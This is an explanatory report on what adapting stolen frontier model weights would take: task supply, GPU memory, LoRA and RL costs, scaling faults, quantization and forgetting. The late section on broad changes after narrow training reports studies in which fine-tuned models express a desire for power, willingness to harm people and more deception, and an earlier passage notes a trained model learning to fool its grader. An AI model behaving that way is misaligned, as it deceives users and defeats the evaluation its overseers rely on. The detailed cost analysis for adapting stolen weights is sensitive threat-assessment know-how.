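Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5, which suggests that the approach also works on very large models. Lacking the developer's tasks is therefore a smaller obstacle for a thief in programming than vendors' prices imply. But the method needs working seed problems and a reliable way to check the new ones. In scientific code, a slow and simple program often can't supply the right answer, so *BenchEvolver* had to check instead whether a second solution, written from the problem text alone, passed the tests. The method doesn't work where no program can score the answer.

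### Where tasks run out before compute

On a small or medium budget, compute limits the training of a stolen base model more than the supply of tasks does, at least in mathematics and code. Public collections hold far more problems than such a run can use. Nvidia's smaller model reached its best checkpoint after 39 steps of 64 problems, or 2,496 in all, fewer than the 2,847 available. For the 550-billion-parameter model, the tasks were ready, but RL exceeded the team's compute budget.

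Most free tasks are too easy for a finished model, so an adapter who starts from one would probably run out of good tasks before compute, except perhaps in programming, where a model that writes its own tasks could change this balance. On a small budget the adapter can afford little of either, since $10,000 buys only 5 to 50 tasks at the usual prices. At the top of the medium band, $1 million would buy about 1,000 tasks at $1,000 each. A training run over all of them would cost perhaps $120,000 in compute on the corrected Mechanize figures, about an eighth of the cost of the tasks.

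Organisations with large budgets are short of people who can keep the quality up. A vendor's founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't very hard, but managing them and checking their work is. A neolab researcher said it was hard to make sure that contractors weren't handing the job to a language model. Money helps with this only slowly, which favours organisations that already have teams that can do this work, including state-backed laboratories.

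The shortage is worst in fields where work is hard to check automatically. In a company blog post, Gradient names accounting, finance and hardware design as areas where correctness depends on context and good task data needs experts. Even in software, tests can show that a repair works but not that it is well designed. For slide presentations, vendors hire consultants and designers to write a marking scheme. Another model may then do the marking, and the model being trained could learn to fool it.

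Finished models also still have room to improve in these fields. Halluminate tested seven frontier models on 88 tasks that working deal professionals wrote and reviewed, based on real company acquisitions. The best model averaged 51%. One task involved 160 files, 21 emails and four meeting notes, with terms that changed along the way. The models often left out required changes or relied on instructions that later ones had replaced. To train a stolen model to avoid these mistakes, a thief would need professionals who know what a correct document looks like, and new cases each time the model mastered the old ones.

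## What hardware does it take to fine-tune a trillion-parameter model?

Even with good tasks and reliable checkers, someone adapting a model needs machines that can hold it. One or two GPUs are enough for a small model. For a model the size of Kimi K2.5, which Cursor used as the starting point for Composer 2, memory determines the minimum number of machines needed for any training, however short the run.

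### The memory sum

At 8 bits, or one byte, per weight, Kimi K2.5's 1.04 trillion parameters take up 1.04 terabytes (TB), and at 16 bits 2.08 TB. That is enough to run the model, but full fine-tuning has to store more for every weight. The training program calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the loss. Adam, the usual method for applying these changes, also keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. In the simplest arrangement, each of these numbers takes 4 bytes:

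4 (weight) + 4 (gradient) + 4 + 4 (two averages) = 16 bytes per parameter

For 1.04 trillion parameters, that comes to 16.6 TB. The table compares Nvidia's recent GB300 chip, which has 288 gigabytes (GB) of memory, with the older H800, an 80 GB chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

| In memory | Bytes per parameter | Total | GB300s needed | H800s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights at 4 bits | 0.5 | 0.52 TB | 2 | 7 |
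| Frozen weights at 8 bits | 1 | 1.04 TB | 4 | 13 |
| Frozen weights at 16 bits | 2 | 2.08 TB | 8 | 26 |
| Full fine-tuning | 16 | 16.6 TB | 58 | 208 |

These are minimums, because the GPUs also have to store activations, the intermediate results needed to calculate the gradients. In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026), Applied Compute, a company that trains models for businesses, gives an example from its work with Kimi K3, Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter successor to K2.5. With about 100,000 tokens on each GPU, a straightforward version of one small function in the model used more than 100 GB per GPU. Rewriting the function saved about 90 GB, a third of each GPU's memory.

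Teams also use more GPUs than the minimum to finish sooner. By the same calculation, 31 GB300s could hold Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Ultra for full fine-tuning, but Ficek and colleagues used 128 for its SFT, with up to 262,000 tokens packed into each training sequence. They used 64 for the 30-billion-parameter model, which would fit on two.

Renting eight servers with eight GPUs each costs about $3,000 a day at $2 per GPU-hour, so a few days of full fine-tuning at this size would fit in the small budget. It would be harder for a thief to find someone who would rent out 64 of the newest GPUs, with fast connections between them, without asking what they are for.

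LoRA needs much less memory than full fine-tuning, because frozen weights have no gradients or running averages and can stay at 8 bits. The weights then take 1.04 TB. One server with eight GB300s has 2.3 TB, leaving about 1.26 TB for the adapter and the activations.

The adapter can take up a good part of that. An adapter with 1% as many parameters as the model needs 166 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. O'Neill and colleagues trained a rank-64 adapter on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, and it had 8.4% as many parameters as the model. At that share, an adapter for Kimi K2.5 would need 1.4 TB, more than the frozen model itself, and the server would not have enough memory. The share falls at lower ranks and in models with larger matrices, so a real adapter for Kimi K2.5 would probably be much smaller.

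Using a single server also requires the newest chips. vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct*, a guide to running an earlier Moonshot model of about the same size, lists 16 H800s as the minimum for running the 8-bit weights on texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

### Why the arithmetic is cheaper than the memory

Each MoE layer in Kimi K2.5 has 384 experts and uses eight for each token, so about 32 billion of the model's parameters are active at a time. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter, or about 190 billion operations per token. A dense model with 1.04 trillion parameters would need 6.2 trillion, over 30 times as many.

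The memory doesn't shrink in the same way, because the next token may need a different eight experts. A batch of thousands of tokens will use nearly all of them, so every expert has to be available. Hyperstack, a company that rents out GPUs, makes the same point about Kimi K3, which uses 16 of its 896 experts per token. K3 needs about as much arithmetic as a 104-billion-parameter model but has to store all 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, the parameters should take 1.4 TB, and Hyperstack measured 1.56 TB.

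The standard way to deal with this is sharding, which means splitting the model across many GPUs. The total stays the same but is spread out, and the GPUs have to exchange data constantly. Cursor placed the experts of Composer 2 across groups of eight GPUs, so each token has to be sent to the GPUs that hold its experts and the results have to be sent back. For RL, Cursor also split each long text across eight GPUs. A token near the end of a text takes more work than one near the start, because the model compares it with everything before it. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor evened out the work by cutting each text into twice as many pieces as there were GPUs and giving each GPU one early piece and one late piece. The first GPU gets pieces 1 and 16, the second gets pieces 2 and 15, and so on.

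CPU offloading moves part of the sum into a server's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than a GPU's. Applied Compute keeps 16-bit working weights on the GPUs, at 2 bytes per parameter. Main memory originally held another 12 bytes per parameter:

4 (a more precise copy of the weight) + 2 + 2 (two averages) + 4 (gradient) = 12 bytes

For a model the size of Kimi K2.5, this arrangement would put about 2.1 TB of weights on the GPUs and 12.5 TB in main memory. Because Adam updates each weight independently, Applied Compute could send the gradients to main memory in small portions, using and then discarding each one. This saves nearly all of the 4 bytes per weight that the gradients would otherwise take. Feng and Bertoncini report that this and the cut in activations together reduced the number of GPUs per copy of the model in training by about 40%.

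Low precision helps most with frozen weights. Weights being trained need higher precision because the updates are tiny. In the usual 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.0001 to a weight of 1 would leave it at 1. Applied Compute therefore keeps a 32-bit copy and applies the updates to it.

### LoRA runs on the largest open models

The cheapest documented hardware setup uses KTransformers, free software that keeps most of an MoE model in main memory. Its developers report fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, using LoRA with 70 GB of GPU memory and 1.3 TB of main memory. The weights take up 1.3 TB at 16 bits, so Kimi K2.5 would need about 2.1 TB of main memory with the same method. According to KTransformers' notes on the method, two to four RTX 4090 gaming cards supply enough GPU memory. The developers tested the software on imitating a style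 of dialogue, translating in a particular tone and answering medical questions, and they report results within hours. These tasks are closer to teaching a manner of answering than a hard skill.

LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes the run most relevant to a thief. LMSYS, the group behind SGLang, widely used free software for running language models, trained a LoRA with RL on Kimi K3, a model nearly three times the size of Kimi K2.5. Training took 12 hours on 64 GB300s and raised K3's score on AIME 2024 from 43.3% to 76.7%. Those 768 GPU-hours would cost about $1,500 at $2 per GPU-hour, or $3,100 at $4.

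The trainer and the copies of the model that generated the attempts ran on the same 64 GPUs. The trainer used 16-bit precision, while the copies used Moonshot's published 4-bit weights, which stayed frozen. After each update, LMSYS sent the copies only the new adapter. They added its effect, at 16 bits, to the output of the frozen weights.

The gain, from 13 to 23 correct answers out of 30, is weak evidence. A strong model allowed to reason at length would normally start far above 43.3%, since VibeThinker reached 80.3% on the same test with 1.5 billion parameters. Something in the set-up, such as a short limit on answer length, probably held K3 back at the start, and RL may mainly have taught it to work within that limit. The run does show that LoRA with RL can be run on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and that half a day of it is cheap.

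Applied Compute went further and set up full fine-tuning of K3. As a test, it used RL to train K3 as a coding agent on a long, difficult task. After 50 steps, which took less than a day, K3 matched the performance that a model of about 300 billion parameters had reached in several days. Feng and Bertoncini add that, in their experience, larger models generally improve faster on new tasks. Their company sells this service and they give no scores, but the claim matters because a stolen frontier model could be larger still.

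| Model | Training | Hardware | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | LoRA | 70 GB of GPU memory, 1.3 TB of main memory | none given |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, 550 billion | SFT | 128 GB300s | 45.5 to 50.7 on IOI 2025 |
| Kimi K2.5, 1.04 trillion | continued pretraining and full RL | B300s, with GPUs in three regions | 36.0 to 61.3 on CursorBench |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | LoRA with RL | 64 GB300s for 12 hours | 43.3 to 76.7 on AIME 2024 |

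Ordinary customers can fine-tune a model this large without supplying the memory themselves. Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* advertises LoRA training priced by the token. The company keeps one copy of the base weights in memory for many customers' adapters, so each extra adapter costs it almost nothing to run. Someone keeping a model secret couldn't share that expense and would have to pay for the whole copy.

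They would also have to write much of the software. LMSYS could reuse most of its existing code for Kimi K2.5 because that model closely resembles older open models. K3 has a new kind of attention and a new way of combining its experts, among other changes, and LMSYS built support for it with help from Moonshot and Nvidia. A closed developer's model may be just as unusual, and a thief would have to build support for it without the developer's help.

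### Why RL costs more than SFT

SFT trains on existing text, so a GPU can process all the tokens of an example in parallel, and whoever is adapting the model can reuse examples or download ones that somebody else paid for. RL needs new attempts after every update, and the model has to write them one token at a time.

Ficek and colleagues report that each GPU performed about 397 trillion operations a second during SFT of their smaller model. At that rate, each GPU would process about 1,200 tokens a second when training the 550-billion-parameter model, which has 55 billion active parameters. The true figure is probably lower, because attention on very long texts needs extra arithmetic. When the larger model generated answers at 16-bit precision, each GPU produced 199 tokens a second. By this rough comparison, generating a token takes up to six times as much GPU time as training on it, and RL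 requires both.

Each step of Nvidia's RL run on the smaller model could also use up to 261 million tokens, from 1,024 attempts of up to 255,144 tokens each. *BenchEvolver* used the same number of attempts per step to train gpt-oss-20b but limited each to 24,000 tokens, so its maximum was less than a tenth as high.

Most attempts stop well before the limit. The version of Ultra that learned from GLM-5.2 averaged about 84,000 tokens per answer on the IOI 2025 problems. At that length, one step of RL on Ultra would produce 86 million tokens and take about 120 GPU-hours, or $240 at $2 per GPU-hour. The next table extends that estimate to longer runs, counting only the generation of attempts and not training or failed runs.

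| Length of run | Attempts | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 steps, as on Nvidia's smaller model | 40,000 | 4,700 | $9,400 |
| 1,000 steps | 1 million | 120,000 | $240,000 |
| As many attempts as DeepSeek's R1-Zero | 5.3 million | 630,000 | $1.25 million |

Ficek and colleagues ruled out RL on Ultra as beyond their budget, but by this estimate a run as short as the one on the smaller model would not have been expensive for Nvidia. The team was more likely limited by how many GPUs it could reserve for long enough to make a real difference. It had up to 760 GB300s during the contest, but only to run the finished system.

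Adding GPUs doesn't make a single long attempt faster. LMSYS served Kimi K3 one request at a time at about 113 tokens a second, and at that speed an attempt of 255,144 tokens takes 38 minutes. Speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass, raised the speed to about 423 tokens a second, which would cut the time to 10 minutes. If the trainer waits for the slowest attempt in every step, most of the GPUs sit idle for much of the run.

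Cursor avoided this by running the trainer and the machines that generate attempts independently. The generating machines switch to newer weights as soon as they arrive, even partway through an attempt. Some tokens therefore come from a slightly older version of the model than the one in training, which makes the updates less accurate. To keep the gap small, Cursor had to send out new weights after every step. It sent only the differences, a few gigabytes for a model with over a trillion parameters, through ordinary cloud storage to clusters in the United States and Europe that had no direct link to the trainer.

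So RL at this scale doesn't need a single large site. A thief could spread the machines that generate text, which use much of the computing power, over several smaller rented clusters. Updating the weights would still take dozens of GPUs with fast connections, unless the thief used LoRA.

Offloading on cheap hardware is too slow for RL on long reasoning. KTransformers reports 88 output tokens a second from DeepSeek-R1 on a server with eight mid-range GPUs, and at that speed a single RL step of 86 million tokens would take 11 days. Such hardware is good enough for SFT on a modest set of examples.

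### What goes wrong at this scale

In RL, one program generates the attempts and another calculates the weight updates. Both must compute nearly the same probability for each token, and in an MoE model small rounding differences can prevent this. For every token, each of Kimi K2.5's roughly 60 MoE layers scores its experts and picks the top eight, for a total of nearly 500 picks. When two experts have almost equal scores, a rounding difference in the last digit can make the two programs pick different ones. The trainer then calculates the token's probability using experts that weren't used to generate it, which adds noise to the update.

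Cursor fixed most of this with a method called router replay. The program that generates the attempts records which experts it used for every token in every layer, and the trainer uses the same ones. Copying exactly can still cause problems when a recorded expert has a very low score in the trainer. In those cases, Cursor replaced it with one of the trainer's own choices, which reduced the worst mismatches.

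Rounding caused more serious trouble in Nvidia's NVFP4, the 4-bit format that Cursor used for speed. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the format also stores scales that stretch those values over the right range. One of the scales in the original format covers everything the GPU is processing at once. In a simplified version with only that scale, if the largest number in a batch is 8, the values might be 1 apart. If another text in the batch contained an 80, the values would have to be 10 apart, and every number below 5 would round to zero. The precision of one text thus depends on the other texts in its batch. Cursor found that this made RL diverge, meaning the model got worse. The shared scale also leaked information from later tokens into earlier ones. Giving each token its own scale solved both problems but made the calculation slower.

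A smaller detail had the same effect. GPUs can divide numbers exactly or use a faster approximation. Cursor's training diverged after about a hundred RL steps when the NVFP4 rounding step used the approximation, which had never caused trouble in an 8-bit format. At the $240 per step estimated above, an adapter would have spent about $24,000 on generating the model's attempts before the fault appeared, and would then have to find the cause among many possibilities.

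Applied Compute's worst fault came from a shortcut in programs such as SGLang, which multiply two sets of K3's weights together when they load the model and reuse the result to save time. The weights kept changing during RL but the stored result did not, so the model wrote its attempts with a mixture of new and old weights. Feng and Bertoncini say this silently corrupted the attempts until they had the program recalculate the result after every update.

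Training can also upset the routing. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes the pretraining of a 400-billion-parameter MoE model by the companies Arcee AI and Prime Intellect. In the first few runs, the router sent more and more tokens to some experts until others collapsed, and the model stopped improving. Three fixes each helped for a while. The team was short of time, so it then made six changes at once, including a switch from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. The problem went away, but it is not known which change fixed it. This failure is less likely when post-training a finished MoE model, because the router already works and training changes the model less, though long continued pretraining might cause it.

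The same project shows that plenty of hardware doesn't guarantee good post-training. Sirovatka and colleagues had 2,048 B300s but spent most of their time on pretraining, which left only a little for SFT and a short RL stage. The resulting model scored 24.4% on AIME 2025. The chips were new and failed intermittently, so the team set an alarm for whenever three minutes passed without a completed training step.

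Saving checkpoints is also slow. A full training checkpoint of Kimi K3, which has to include Adam's running averages, takes up about 28 TB. Applied Compute's shared storage could write 5 to 6 GB a second, so each save took 75 to 90 minutes until the company rewrote its checkpointing software.

### What quantization cost Nvidia's model

Quantization makes a model faster to run, but the rounding can make it less capable. Ficek and colleagues measured both effects on the version of Ultra they used in their unofficial attempt at IOI 2026. They rounded it to NVFP4 after training, using 1,000 sequences from the training data to choose the scales, and tested it on the IOI 2025 problems with one attempt each.

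| Precision | Speculative decoding | Score | Tokens per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | – | 59.4% | 199 |
| NVFP4 | off | 53.5% | 346 |
| NVFP4 | on | 52.9% | 699 |
| NVFP4, as in the contest | on | 52.8% | 737 |

The contest version was 3.7 times as fast as the 16-bit model and scored 6.6 points lower. Quantization made the model 1.7 times as fast and accounted for 5.9 of the 6.6 points lost. Speculative decoding then doubled the speed with almost no further loss.

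SFT on GLM-5.2's traces had raised the score by 13.9 points, and quantization erased nearly half of that gain. Quantizing still made sense for the contest problems, because Nvidia wanted as many attempts as possible within a few hours and had a grader to identify the good ones. Someone who asks the model once and has no grader would get a weaker model.

Low precision doesn't always do this much harm. Moonshot published Kimi K3 with its experts already at 4 bits, and both LMSYS and Applied Compute trained from that version. Feng and Bertoncini compared a 16-bit trainer with two copies of K3 that generated attempts, one at 16 bits and one at 4, and found about the same mismatch with each. They suggest this is because only 47% of K3's active parameters are at low precision, compared with about 97% in GLM-5.2. The 4-bit copy also ran well on two servers instead of the four that the 16-bit copy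 needed.

A thief who took a quantized copy from a developer's servers could therefore probably still fine-tune it, for instance by training a 16-bit LoRA on top of the frozen weights. The developer would already have checked that the rounding did little harm, since it was serving that copy to customers. A thief who took a 16-bit copy and rounded it without the developer's tools would be more likely to see a loss like Nvidia's.

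## What can further training damage in a finished model?

Nvidia measured how much performance its model lost to quantization by running the same test before and after. Further training can also remove abilities, often in areas that the people adapting the model never test. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Further training can damage more in a finished model than in a base model. The model uses the same weights for every task, so a change that makes one token more likely in a chemistry answer also slightly shifts what it writes elsewhere. Its developer dealt with this by training in rounds, testing the results and choosing among versions. If someone then trains the model only on programming tasks, the loss does not penalise it for getting worse at following instructions or answering medical questions.

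### Forgotten knowledge and skills

In *RL's Razor*, the best-known comparison of SFT and RL, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) started from a small finished model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct. They trained dozens of copies with different settings on each of three subjects (mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools), then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. Among copies that had learned the new subject equally well, those trained with RL scored nearly as well on these benchmarks as the original model, while those trained with SFT scored considerably worse. The damage was worst in mathematics, where even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp drop on the unrelated benchmarks.

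Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict the loss. The size of the change in the weights did not do so reliably. What worked better was the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's answers on the new task have drifted from the original's:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y | x) · log( π₀(y | x) / π(y | x) )

Here π₀ is the original model, π is the trained one, and the sum runs over every possible answer y to a request x. Suppose the original solves a kind of problem by method A in 60% of attempts, solves it by method B in 10%, and fails in 30%. Training that strengthens whatever already works might change those rates to 84% method A, 14% method B and 2% failure, for a drift of 0.58. Training it to imitate a teacher model that always uses method B might change them to 1%, 97% and 2%, for a drift of 3.04. Both versions succeed 98% of the time, but the second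 has drifted about five times as far from the original.

A curve based on this drift accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a toy experiment with images. RL tends to produce little drift because it trains on the model's own attempts. SFT can also keep drift low with the right examples. In the toy experiment, SFT on examples chosen to minimise drift caused even less forgetting than RL did.

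Drift may not be the whole explanation. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and found that RL preserved more of the model's circuits, the groups of components that work together on a function, even when the KL measure did not show the RL version to be closer to the original. Part of the tradeoff is that RL improved the model less on the new task.

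Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that most comparisons with RL have been unfair to SFT, because RL typically trains on several attempts at each problem, while SFT trains on a single worked solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on mathematics and tested it on other subjects, with benchmarks including MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) and C-Eval (Chinese exam questions).

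| Training | AIME 2024 | MMLU-Pro | C-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 9.2 | 40.1 |
| RL | 14.2 | 45.7 | 43.6 |
| SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions | 13.8 | 19.4 | 42.4 |
| SFT on a 70/30 mixture of the two sources | 13.4 | 21.3 | 47.8 |
| SFT on a stronger model's solutions | 13.9 | 1.1 | 36.5 |

All four trained versions are about equal in mathematics, so someone who checked only AIME would think them interchangeable. The model that scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro probably stopped giving its answers in a form that the test recognises, rather than forgetting nearly everything, because most of the questions have ten answer choices and guessing would score about 10%. This is still a serious regression for anyone using the model.

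Hou and colleagues found that SFT matched or slightly outperformed RL on general reasoning when given as many attempts as RL had used, about 138,000 including wrong ones. The best result came from a mixture in which 90% of the solutions were from the RL-trained model. Someone adapting stolen weights would therefore have to pay for an RL run before getting the best examples for SFT.

RL can also cause forgetting. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a finished Google model, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one model's score rose while the other's fell. SFT on solutions from a larger Qwen model lowered Gemma's scores on every test outside mathematics, while Qwen3-14B-Base improved on some tests of knowledge and planning.

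Cheng and colleagues think Gemma was damaged more because its teacher came from a different model family. But Gemma was also the finished model of the two, so the experiment can't show whether the damage was greater because the teacher was unfamiliar or because Gemma had more ability to lose.

One explanation for forgetting is that training changes which strategies the model chooses. RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems, roughly in proportion to how often the model already used it, whereas SFT strengthens only the strategies that the teacher demonstrated. If another task needs a strategy that training made less likely, the model gets worse at that task even though it can still carry out the strategy. The mathematical version of this argument uses a much simplified model, so it is more useful for showing how forgetting could happen than for predicting how much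 will occur.

### Instruction following and tool use

Huan and colleagues found that RL on mathematics, unlike SFT, left a model's ability to follow instructions intact. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports the finding about RL. It compared models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 with versions trained further by RL, and found almost no loss on IFEval, which tests whether replies obey checkable instructions such as a word limit. Loss of instruction following is therefore mainly a risk of SFT, and O'Neill and colleagues saw that it grows when training repeats the same examples too often.

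There is much less evidence about tool use. Shenfeld and colleagues treated it as a skill to learn, and none of their six tests measured whether a model had lost it. An agent has to write its tool requests in an exact format, often hundreds of times in a session, so a small change in habits could do a lot of harm. Such habits can shift during RL, when Composer 2 sometimes neglected every tool but the command line. Nobody seems to have measured the risk an adapter would take by training a stolen agent on plain question-and-answer examples.

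### Fewer ways of solving a problem

Further training can make a model more accurate but less varied. Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen3-14B-Base and from the version trained with RL on mathematics, then had a language model sort the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model's 16 answers used three approaches, while all 16 from the RL-trained model used the same one.

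Despite the loss, 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. With only 16 samples, some of those strategies may have been rare in the original rather than absent.

Variety matters most to someone who makes many attempts and keeps the best, as Nvidia did at the programming olympiad. Like Yue and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues usually found that RL raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k at many attempts (1,024 in Cheng's tests), especially in mathematics. The exception was BoxNet, a puzzle that the original Qwen model rarely solved, where RL on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. So a thief would more likely gain coverage on tasks where the stolen model is weak and lose it where the model is already good.

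Further training can reduce the variety of a model's answers, but a finished model may already have lost most of that variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two versions of a model, Think and Instruct, through post-training and measured how much the meaning of their answers varied. RL on the Instruct version removed 37% of the base model's diversity on school word problems. The Think version had lost its diversity before RL began, and RL increased it on most tasks. A third version, which went straight from pretraining to RL, kept 93% on average. Further training may therefore do little more to reduce the variety of a stolen reasoning model's answers.

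### Broad changes after narrow training

Training on one narrow task can also change how a model behaves in general. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then expressed willingness to harm people and a desire for power in answers to unrelated questions, although the training examples contained neither. They named the effect emergent misalignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result on GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models. Any fine-tuning can slightly worsen a model's behaviour, so they also trained a copy of each model on secure code and compared the two copies. A separate model scored the answers from 0 (worst behaved) to 10 (best behaved). The table shows the difference in score between the copies in two runs for the five models that showed an effect.

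| Model | Parameters | Gap, first run | Gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34, not significant | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99, not significant | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34, not significant | 1.00 |

The two DeepSeek rows compare a base model with its finished version, which deteriorated about twice as much. This is direct evidence that further training can do more damage to a finished model, though for only one kind of damage and one pair of models. Across all the models, those that initially behaved better also deteriorated more, but Schreiber and Goldstein caution that this may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

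Only the two finished models with more than 200 billion parameters showed the effect in both runs, so a stolen frontier model would probably be large enough to be vulnerable. Other training data can damage smaller models too. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), narrow training on risky financial data raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found the effect in all four models it tested, including one whose pretraining data had made it misbehave much less beforehand.

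Other results suggest that the effect is fragile. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), it depends heavily on superficial features of the training data, which can also change conclusions about whether it is permanent. The measured rate also depends on the test questions. Betley and colleagues measured 20% misaligned answers on eight questions they had picked afterwards for interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

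A thief might not care whether a model has good values, but still needs truthful answers from it. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication on GPT-4o, deception rose the most, by 23.1 percentage points. The narrow training on financial data also lowered Llama's score on MASK, a test of honesty, from 56.3% to 46.2%. Someone who adapts a model for one narrow job could end up with a model that misleads them.

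The damage appears late in training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model as it trained and looked for the last one without a significant gap. In five of the seven affected runs, that copy had already learned at least 90% of the new task, and in the worst case it had learned 75%. Stopping early can therefore avoid significant damage while keeping most of the new learning, provided that the person adapting the model has a test that shows when to stop.

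Early stopping is a less complete remedy than those figures suggest. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews several other remedies after which ordinary tests found little bad behaviour, but certain prompts, some of them harmless, still brought it out.

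### Overtraining concerns pretraining

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues report that long pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. They gave the same instruction tuning to checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. The base model kept improving as pretraining went on, but the tuned versions got worse after about 2.5 trillion tokens. The tuned version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored 2% to 3% lower than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and no better than the one pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

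Springer and colleagues explain this by arguing that models become more sensitive to weight changes as pretraining continues. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models, it did more harm to those that had been pretrained longer. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so at some point the harm it does exceeds the benefit of the extra pretraining.

The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model did not show the decline at up to 3 trillion tokens. The smaller model's threshold is about 2,500 tokens per parameter, and the larger one was trained on only about 430. If the threshold rises in proportion to size, which nobody has shown, a trillion-parameter model would reach it after 2.5 quadrillion tokens, about 160 times what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 8B.

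In a later test, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute more of the damage to the end of pretraining, when developers usually lower the learning rate. As the rate falls, the model becomes sharper, meaning that the same small change in the weights alters its output more. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped just when the rate began to fall.

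The two accounts are similar, but the second would be worse for a thief. Many developers lower the learning rate at the end of pretraining whatever the model's size, whereas a frontier model may never reach Springer's token threshold. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is partly correlational and comes mostly from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Springer and colleagues also saw sensitivity rise in small models that had all ended at a learning rate of zero, so the final rate cannot fully explain the rise.

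### Collapse at high learning rates

Further training sometimes destroys a model outright. In *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026) tested offline RL, which trains a model on a fixed collection of scored programs instead of having it make new attempts. Training the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder with half a billion parameters, took 35 minutes on one GPU. With a learning rate of 0.00003, that model's score on simple Python problems peaked after four passes through the data, and by the seventh pass it solved none. Similar collapses occurred in every model family and size they tested, up to 7 billion parameters.

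Before a collapse, the probabilities the model gave to tokens in the training programs spread far apart. The variance of their logarithms stayed below 0.12 at the lowest learning rates but reached 4,095 in one collapsed run. That is a standard deviation of 64, and a difference of 64 in the logarithm makes one token about 10²⁸ times as likely as another.

The training formula suggests a reason:

L = −(1/N) · Σ Aᵢ · log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

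For an incorrect program, the advantage Aᵢ is negative, so the loss falls without limit as the program's probability approaches zero. In ordinary RL, the model soon stops writing that program, so training no longer pushes its probability down. In offline RL, the same incorrect programs appear in every pass over the data, which lowers their probability further each time.

Anand and colleagues recommend learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.00005 and stopping before the collapse. Some models collapsed at rates within that range, so avoiding collapse depends largely on when training stops. They trained only base models on fixed data, so the experiment gives no collapse threshold for a finished model in ordinary RL. It does suggest that a low-cost run can look successful for several passes and then fail completely, leaving someone who saved only the last checkpoint with just the original model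 to go back to.

### What the remedies cost

A lower learning rate is the simplest protection. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters at various rates and found that, at the same training loss, those trained at higher rates had lost more of their general ability. A larger training step changed the model's internal representations proportionally but reduced the loss less than proportionally. Several small steps therefore reach the same loss as one large step while changing the representations less.

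A lower learning rate requires more steps, and Anand and colleagues found that a rate can be too low to teach the model anything. Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of its usual value, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task. However, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow task and found no strong run that behaved better at a similar or lower training loss. Slow training and early stopping may therefore reduce misalignment mostly by leaving the last part of the task unlearned.

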